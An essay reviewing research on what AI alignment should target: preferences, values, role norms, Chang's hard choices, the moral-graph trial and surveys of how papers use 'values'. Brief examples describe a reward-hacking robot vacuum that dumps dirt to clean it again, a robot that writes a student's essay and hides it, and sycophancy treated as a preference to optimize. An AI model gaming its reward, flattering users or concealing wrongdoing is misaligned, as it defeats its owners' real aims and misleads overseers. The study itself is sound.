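1. People act roughly as though they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
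3. An AI aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Few people defend all four as a single theory, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

Gabriel had objected that the preferences people reveal may be harmful or misinformed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even harmless, well-informed preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. They describe someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. On their account, she judges each option by several standards and tries to weigh the results against one another before she decides.

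An observer who records only the decision misses most of this. Suppose two women stay, one because she values political freedom and the other because her mother is ill. If the government abolishes elections, the first may leave and the second probably won't. Their recorded preferences were identical, so a machine that had learned only those preferences would predict the same choice for both.

Someone facing that choice may also be unable to rank the options, and a utility function can't represent an incomplete ranking. Defenders of the second thesis reply that gaps in a person's ranking leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she has a ticket for a week in the mountains and can't rank it against a week at the beach. A trader offers to swap it for a beach ticket, and she agrees. He then offers to swap back for $10. She can't rank the mountains with $10 less to spend against the beach either,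 so she agrees again and ends up with her original ticket, $10 poorer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second trade. They conclude that a rational agent can leave some options unranked, and that AI designers can too. A machine with a complete ranking of careers might steer people towards the one at the top before they had formed a preference of their own.

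The third thesis runs into a problem that Soares and Russell had already raised: people's preferences change, and a machine may cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if satisfying preferences is the only test, a system that respects people's choices can get the same score as one that shapes what they want.

Against the fourth thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Designers can count the answers to learn what people would enjoy, but the count will mislead them about what the chatbot ought to do, because the question left out the writers' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, however many people answer yes.

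Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target of alignment, but not to collecting them. People construct preferences from their values, so preferences are evidence of those values, and a machine can learn from them.

### Norms for a role

They would instead align each AI system with the norms that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They think Gabriel's target, what an AI morally ought to do, is too abstract to put into practice, and that a social role makes it more specific.

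They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It respects her values, which sometimes take priority over her latest request, and it may refuse to help her hurt someone. Nadia's assistant might remind her that she stopped smoking three weeks ago and ask whether she still wants the cigarettes.

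They also argue that RLHF already works roughly like this, although its users describe it differently. The contractors for InstructGPT judged how well an answer followed the instructions, or whether it was truthful or harmful, rather than reporting what they personally liked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. For example, a vegetarian can judge which of two steak recipes is clearer even though she doesn't want to eat steak.

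This reading fits the InstructGPT project well. It also explains why a reward model trained for one task may be a poor guide for others, since an answer can be a good example of its kind without being good for its reader.

The people a system affects would negotiate its norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is more realistic than expecting a company to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially. They also think people will agree on rules more easily than on a single ranking of outcomes. Where no agreement exists, they suggest using the norms people would agree to. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because someone has to predict that agreement, and a company could easily predict one that suited it.

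### What can be said for preferences

The best defence of preferences is that researchers can measure them, and that using them doesn't require a developer to decide what is good. Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how close a chatbot comes to the ideal of a good assistant. If a company's engineers disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle, they can ask its users instead of deciding themselves.

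Developers still make some of these decisions before anyone records a preference. OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test and told them which qualities to look for. Measuring preferences also requires rules, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing some principles of rationality in advance. If someone prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea, for example, the system would infer that she prefers coffee to tea without asking her. This would keep circular preferences out of the data, but it would also prevent the system from detecting them when they exist.

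The first half of the defence is an argument for preferences as evidence, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. The second half is more of a challenge to them, because a company that writes its own norms for a good assistant decides a great deal for its users, whereas collecting preferences gives at least some outsiders a say.

Others reject preferences more completely. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent, widely shared preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, and that AI should serve people's aspirations instead. But it identifies these aspirations with what people want when they reflect on the AI they would like to encounter, such as one that is accurate and doesn't flatter them. Such aspirations are close to informed preferences, so the proposal mostly changes which preferences count rather than abandoning them.

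### Chang: values as inputs

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, wants a more radical change. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarizes a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that preferences differ from values and that AI design rests on two mistakes about values.

The first mistake is to pursue something valuable through a "non-evaluative proxy", a measure that anyone can apply without judging whether a thing is good. For example, a company that wants to hire the best candidate may use a program to find CVs that resemble those of its current staff. The program marks down good applicants whose CVs are different. Chang argues that no such proxy will track a value across a wide range of circumstances. She would have machines process facts about value directly, such as the fact that a candidate is reliable, but she thinks this would work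 only in "small AI", with a separate system for each kind of normative problem.

By her test, a count of clicks looks like a proxy too, because it records which answer people chose and not whether the answer was good. But a machine can't observe reliability directly. It would have to depend on people's judgments, perhaps those of former managers, and a rater who marks one answer as more honest than another is also judging value. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about what raters are doing, RLHF starts with some of the information Chang wants and then discards most of it by reducing each judgment to a score.

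The second mistake is to assume that one option must be better than another, worse or equally good. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang asks the interviewer to choose between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream. He can't say that one is better. They don't seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly larger scoop should make the ice cream better than the pudding, and it may not. Chang calls such options "on a par".

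Chang believes people resolve these choices by committing themselves. Someone who commits to philosophy over law gains a reason to be a philosopher that they didn't have before. A machine might predict that commitment, but it can't make it for them. Chang compares relying on AI for such choices to letting well-meaning parents choose your career and spouse. Their choices may not be bad, but they make you into the person your parents wanted.

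Her proposal, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes it, is that a machine should stop and wait for a human when it faces a hard choice. The 2017 system almost allowed for this, since its raters could say that two clips were impossible to compare. But it left those answers out of its database, so the reward model had no examples of hard choices to learn from.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* disagrees with Chang that picking arbitrarily is always wrong in such cases. The paper seems right about choices like desserts, since an assistant that stopped at every such choice would be useless. Chang's argument is stronger for hiring or foster care, where the choice shapes someone's life. She accepts that the redesign would be expensive. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the publicly funded project she leads to develop it.

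### What people ask for in their own words

Raters can't explain their preferences with a click. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) looks at what people say when they can explain. It uses PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries imagined giving an AI its core principles and wrote a few sentences about how it should behave. One researcher classified all the answers using a list of values adapted from psychology, and a second independently classified a tenth of them. The two agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

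Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49% of respondents, followed by friendliness or care at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Those who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted facts from recognized experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A chatbot that deferred to expert consensus would satisfy the first group but frustrate the third.

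People also wanted opposite things. Of the 229 who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 131 wanted it to be humanlike and 76 did not. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 106 favoured them and 38 opposed them. Many attached conditions to their answers. One respondent, for example, wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

These answers show what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. The sample also included few people from the Global South. But the answers, which averaged forty words, show how much people can express that they can't by choosing A or B.

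People's choices can even go against what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show how a reward model trained on the choices of people who want the truth could still learn to favour falsehoods.

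Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. They trained no model to test this, but the choice formula supports them. If 95 of 100 raters mildly prefer an answer without exclamation marks, the reward model learns a reward gap of about 3 between the two answers. In another comparison, one answer mocks a religion. Seventy-three raters are appalled and reject it, but 27 don't notice the insult and choose it, so the gap is only 1. The chatbot then gets about three times as much reward for avoiding exclamation marks as for avoiding the insult.

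The problem comes from combining every judgment into one score, so it doesn't affect every use of feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that developers can train a separate reward model for each value and give each its own weight. Someone would then have to choose those weights, for example by deciding how much more an insult matters than an exclamation mark.

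## 2024 to 2026: what researchers and AI companies mean by "values"

Some recent work treats the case against preferences as settled. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) refers readers elsewhere for the argument and then assumes that autonomous systems should align with our values. A developer who accepts this still has to decide what to ask people for instead of their choices between two answers.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that people must be able to understand a value, and that it must be clear enough to show whether a chatbot's answer follows it. Developers also need a way to reconcile the values of many people. Klingefjord and colleagues knew of no earlier work on alignment that had dealt with this problem. Gabriel had called values "natural or non-natural facts" about what is good or bad, which they found too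 vague to put into practice. They made a similar complaint about theorists who sum up a value in one word, such as "freedom" or "authenticity".

### What people look for when they choose

Some researchers thought that serving the user's intentions was not enough. Suppose a campaign manager asks an AI to win votes for her party. Under pressure from rival campaigns, the AI may produce propaganda so persuasive that voters can no longer tell what to believe. The AI has understood exactly what she wanted, but most people would agree that it has left society worse off.

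Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion for making choices that is "not merely instrumental". For example, a woman choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. She cares whether it is open only because she can't eat there otherwise. Intimacy is part of what she cherishes in the friendship, so by this definition it is a value.

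They compare their definition with other possible guides for a chatbot, using a message from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do:

| Guide | An example from the left | An example from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Left-wing abortion policies | Right-wing abortion policies |
| Rules | Be "pro-choice" | Follow the word of the religious leader |
| Values, loosely defined | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
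| Values as criteria for choosing | Does the answer encourage her to make her own choice, without imposing another agenda? | Does the answer help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience? |

The criteria in the bottom row, which came from participants in a trial, are specific enough to check a reply against, whereas nobody can tell from the word "tradition" which of two replies is better. The criteria are also easier to combine, since one reply could both encourage the girl to make up her own mind and suggest she talk to an aunt she trusts.

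This agreement comes partly from changing the subject, because neither criterion in the bottom row bears on whether abortion is wrong. Some participants began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and the interviewer then asked about their own choices and what they had paid attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues think that conflicts over values are often illusory, mainly because one side is defending a slogan instead of a value. But many people who call abortion murder are stating a moral belief that they use to settle moral questions, and in the ordinary moral sense that belief is one of their values.

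The definition also differs from Gabriel's in covering what people treat as good rather than what is good. A duellist who watches for insults to his honour and considers this part of living well has a value under this definition. As with Sotala's account of values as learned concepts, developers would need a further test to decide whether a machine should follow that value.

### A vote on which values are wiser

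Klingefjord and colleagues used wisdom as the further test. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, after learning to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second there. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, an idea they took from Taylor, or balance it against other values, an idea they took from Ruth Chang's work on hard choices. Chang's proposal for redesigning AI also draws on that work.

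This resembles the part of Yudkowsky's extrapolation that asks what people would want after growing up further together. But Klingefjord and colleagues credit the idea to Taylor and Chang, and ask people to judge each step instead of having a machine predict what everyone would eventually want.

They tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three things someone might ask a chatbot: the girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4, the language model behind OpenAI's chatbot at the time, interviewed participants about what a chatbot should consider when answering.

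GPT-4 turned each interview into a "values card", which lists what a person pays attention to when she acts on a value. People who all say they value honesty can have quite different cards. One person may attend to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words match what she feels. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, who could edit it until they were satisfied.

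GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moved from one card to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link between the two cards to what they call a moral graph. Participants agreed, for instance, that it is wiser to help a user put her own understanding into words than to give her a bulleted list of viewpoints.

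To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. Suppose participants judge the list of viewpoints wiser than a blunt opinion, and helping the user express herself wiser than the list. A simple count gives the list and the help one win each. In PageRank's usual form, every value starts with 0.15 points and passes 85% of its score to the value that people judged wiser:

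- blunt opinion: 0.15
- list of viewpoints: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28
- help with expressing herself: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39

The help comes out ahead of the blunt opinion because participants chose it over another option, which had been chosen over the blunt opinion. This assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that participants who compared the two directly would also choose the help. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this assumption over a single step, but said it needed more research.

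The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. About three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

A card called "Informed Autonomy" gives some evidence that the method can pick out values that come from experience. The researchers treated the values of women who had considered having an abortion as expert values on that question. As more people took part, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

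Other results are harder to interpret. The graph contained only one small cycle, so majority judgments rarely formed a loop like the one produced by Ann, Ben and Cara's rankings of rights, welfare and virtue. But 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and a graph that links so few of them has little chance of forming cycles. Participants were about as likely to call a card wise for their question if it came from a different question (38.3%) as if it came from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are too general to offer much guidance in any situation.

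The stories are the main weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who answered yes may have been agreeing with a well-told story. They admit that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. Researchers could test the story's influence by showing other participants the same two cards with a story in which the values change in the opposite direction. The trial also tested only whether people accept the graph as a target, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on it for later work.

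### A sentence credited to Russell

Other researchers adopted Gabriel's wording. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and argued that alignment should run in both directions, with people also learning to understand, criticize and adapt to AI. They noted that researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably, so they listed Gabriel's six targets in a table and chose "human values" as the goal. They took this to mean that AI systems do "what people morally ought to do", as individuals or society define it.

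Gabriel had written about what the *AI* morally ought to do. The change may be a slip, but it matters because duties depend on who has them. A father ought to go to his daughter's school play, and if a household robot goes in his place, it has not fulfilled his duty or any duty of its own.

To show that the goal was not new, Shen and colleagues quote Russell as writing in 2014 that, to be helpful and safe, an autonomous system must "align its values with those of the humans in its environment" so that its actions contribute to "the maximization of value for the humans". The same sentence opens the abstract of the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell. Russell may have written it first in the white paper that Shen and colleagues cite, which he dated November 2014.

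In the 2016 paper, at least, the "value" that the human and the robot maximize is their expected reward, so the sentence is not about what anyone morally ought to do. One of the paper's examples of a bad objective is rewarding a robot vacuum cleaner for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot's best strategy is then to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The owner wanted a clean floor, and recognizing the mistake doesn't require a theory of morality.

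Suppose instead that Harriet wants a degree, doesn't care how she gets it, and has an essay due tomorrow. A robot that writes the essay for her and makes sure nobody finds out maximizes value for her in the 2016 sense. If students morally ought to do their own work, the same robot is misaligned in Shen and colleagues' sense.

A reader who sees only the abstract could easily take "values" in the moral sense, because the definition of value comes several pages later. Russell himself had sometimes encouraged this reading, though he later replaced the word because of it. His sentence shows that researchers had long talked about "values", but it doesn't support the moral goal that Shen and colleagues derive from it.

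They later turned the review into a position paper, published in 2025. In it, they argue that the lack of a shared understanding of "alignment" limits progress, and they call on researchers to define the term explicitly.

### Two surveys of the word

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably to name the target of alignment. Their database search for computer science papers published up to November 2023 returned 734 results. They screened these, added papers from bibliographies, and analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the resulting 172 papers. They then read 85 of them in full.

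One person labelled all the passages, and the finding is an observation about the literature without a count. But the choice of papers makes the finding more striking. McKinlay and colleagues looked for papers that tried to define value alignment, and left out those that used "values" in a sense unconnected with ethics or society. If the terms are muddled even in these papers, they are unlikely to be clearer in papers written with less care.

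McKinlay and colleagues suggest treating values as more general and abstract than goals or preferences. People form goals by applying their values to a particular situation. Preferences are priorities among options, and they depend on both values and goals. For example, an old woman in a care home may value her independence. This gives her the goal of dressing herself, so she prefers struggling slowly with her buttons to having a nurse dress her quickly. Someone who knows only her goal can't be sure which value led to it, since she might just dislike being touched.

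This order fits the argument of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct preferences from their values. It reverses the economists' construction, which starts from preferences. But even the review does not keep to it consistently, and soon afterwards describes values as "expressions of our goals".

The language still varies in the journal version by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026). Its abstract describes the usual meaning of value alignment as aligning the behaviour of AI with people's desires, while the first sentence after the abstract refers to people "and their values" and cites page 137 of Russell's *Human Compatible*, as Gabriel does.

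The paper on the theory of value in AI alignment, which found that 82% of its 94 papers let preferences stand in for values, tried to count what McKinlay and colleagues had only observed. Smart and colleagues scored each paper on 13 questions about its view of values:

| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Does not refer to a specific group of people whose values count | 91% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
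| Uses utility maximization in its method | 87% |
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% |
| Bases values on principles | 9% |

Some of the substitutions are odd. The preferences that Zhong and colleagues had tried to optimize in a 2024 paper included being concise, humorous and sycophantic. A user may well prefer an answer that flatters her, but few people would list sycophancy among their values.

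The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers probably raised some of these figures. They started from four well-known papers on training AI with human preferences or feedback, and drew the rest from papers that cite them. Researchers who cite a paper on learning from preferences are more likely to use preferences themselves. The 82% therefore applies to one influential line of research, and a sample that started from work by Gabriel or Yudkowsky might give quite different figures.

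The scoring was also uncertain, so the 79% is best read as "most". Two annotators read each paper and agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined value. But if most papers get the same answer, two people will often agree by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was only 0.22 out of a possible 1, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 68% of cases. Evidently, it is hard to decide what counts as a definition of "value". The annotators agreed better, at 0.47, on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

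Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who optimizes preferences is committed to certain beliefs about human values, including that they are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale. This is too strong, because an engineer can use people's choices as evidence of what they value and still think that values are plural and change over time. Ouyang and colleagues denied that they had captured human values in any broader sense. The criticism is fairer when a paper's stated aim is alignment with human values but its only reported result is how often raters preferred an answer.

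In some of the papers, researchers used language models instead of human raters, often to save time and money. They had one model judge another's answers, or simulated the people whose preferences they wanted. If the judging model learned from human ratings, its choices may still reflect human preferences indirectly, but people who disagree with those choices have no chance to object.

Other researchers apply the word "values" to AI models. A 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues reports that recent language models have coherent value systems and increasingly behave as though they were maximizing a utility function. Smart and colleagues quote the paper and ask whether this should surprise anyone, since developers train the models with methods based on utility theory. As in the story of coffee, juice and tea, "value" here refers to a ranking, and a model's ranking could be perfectly consistent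 even if most people would find it appalling.

*Acceptable Misalignment* distinguishes trying to build artificial moral agents, which would share our values, from teaching a system the values its activities should conform to, without supposing that it holds them. For example, a satnav that avoids the road past a primary school when pupils are going home conforms to its designers' concern for children but has no such concern itself.

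### Principles that companies train on

At OpenAI, "values" has sometimes named a problem to leave for later. A 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues at the company, quoted by Smart and colleagues, includes an assumption headed "No need to solve human values". The assumption is that developers could align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe before anyone answered the philosophical questions of what human values are and how to combine them.

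In this usage, "values" means whatever the engineers have not had to decide. The usage resembles the "preference payload" that Leike and colleagues set aside in 2018, and Arbital's distinction between choosing a goal and loading it into a machine. It is also open to Gabriel's objection that the choice of method may favour some values over others.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" in a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. These are qualities of a good assistant, much like the norms for a social role that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later recommended. An assistant can be honest without knowing what its user ultimately wants or whether moral realism is true. Smart and colleagues found the three words throughout their sample, so one company's description of its product had become a common account of human values. Researchers had often adopted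 the words along with Anthropic's training data, and rarely asked whether the data reflected them.

In 2022 Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI", in which developers write a short list of principles and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. One principle was to choose the response most supportive of "life, liberty, and personal security", which closely follows Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Constitutional AI resembles Gabriel's sixth target, an AI that follows moral principles. He thought human rights were among the principles that people with different outlooks might already share.

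Klingefjord and colleagues thought such principles too general to guide a conversation. They took an exchange in which a tired parent says that a child hates taking Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, and is bored at school, and asked Claude 2.1, an early version, to choose the most relevant principle for each turn. For one reply it chose a principle against giving any impression of medical authority, and for another the principle about life, liberty and security, but neither helps much in deciding what to tell the parent.

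The researchers gave GPT-4 the values cards from their trial for a similar conversation, and thought the cards guided its replies much more clearly. This is an illustration rather than a test, since they wrote up both conversations themselves and one of them played the user. It does show that a values card states what a chatbot should look for, which the chatbot would have to work out for itself from a general principle.

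Anthropic also let the public propose principles in a 2023 project that Klingefjord and colleagues describe. Participants submitted statements and voted on one another's, and the process favoured statements supported by people who otherwise disagreed. The resulting statements included "The AI should be fun", "The AI should not give advice" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

The last of these works like the Arbital placeholder. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both vote for it because each interprets "the right thing" differently, so their agreement on the words doesn't show that they share a value. But when such a phrase is used as an instruction in a constitution, the model that judges the answers has to decide what it means. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that developers would then have no way to know which values the model was using.

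These words also help sell AI products. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company claimed that constitutional AI is value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach. An evaluator would first have to establish which values the claim referred to and whose they were.
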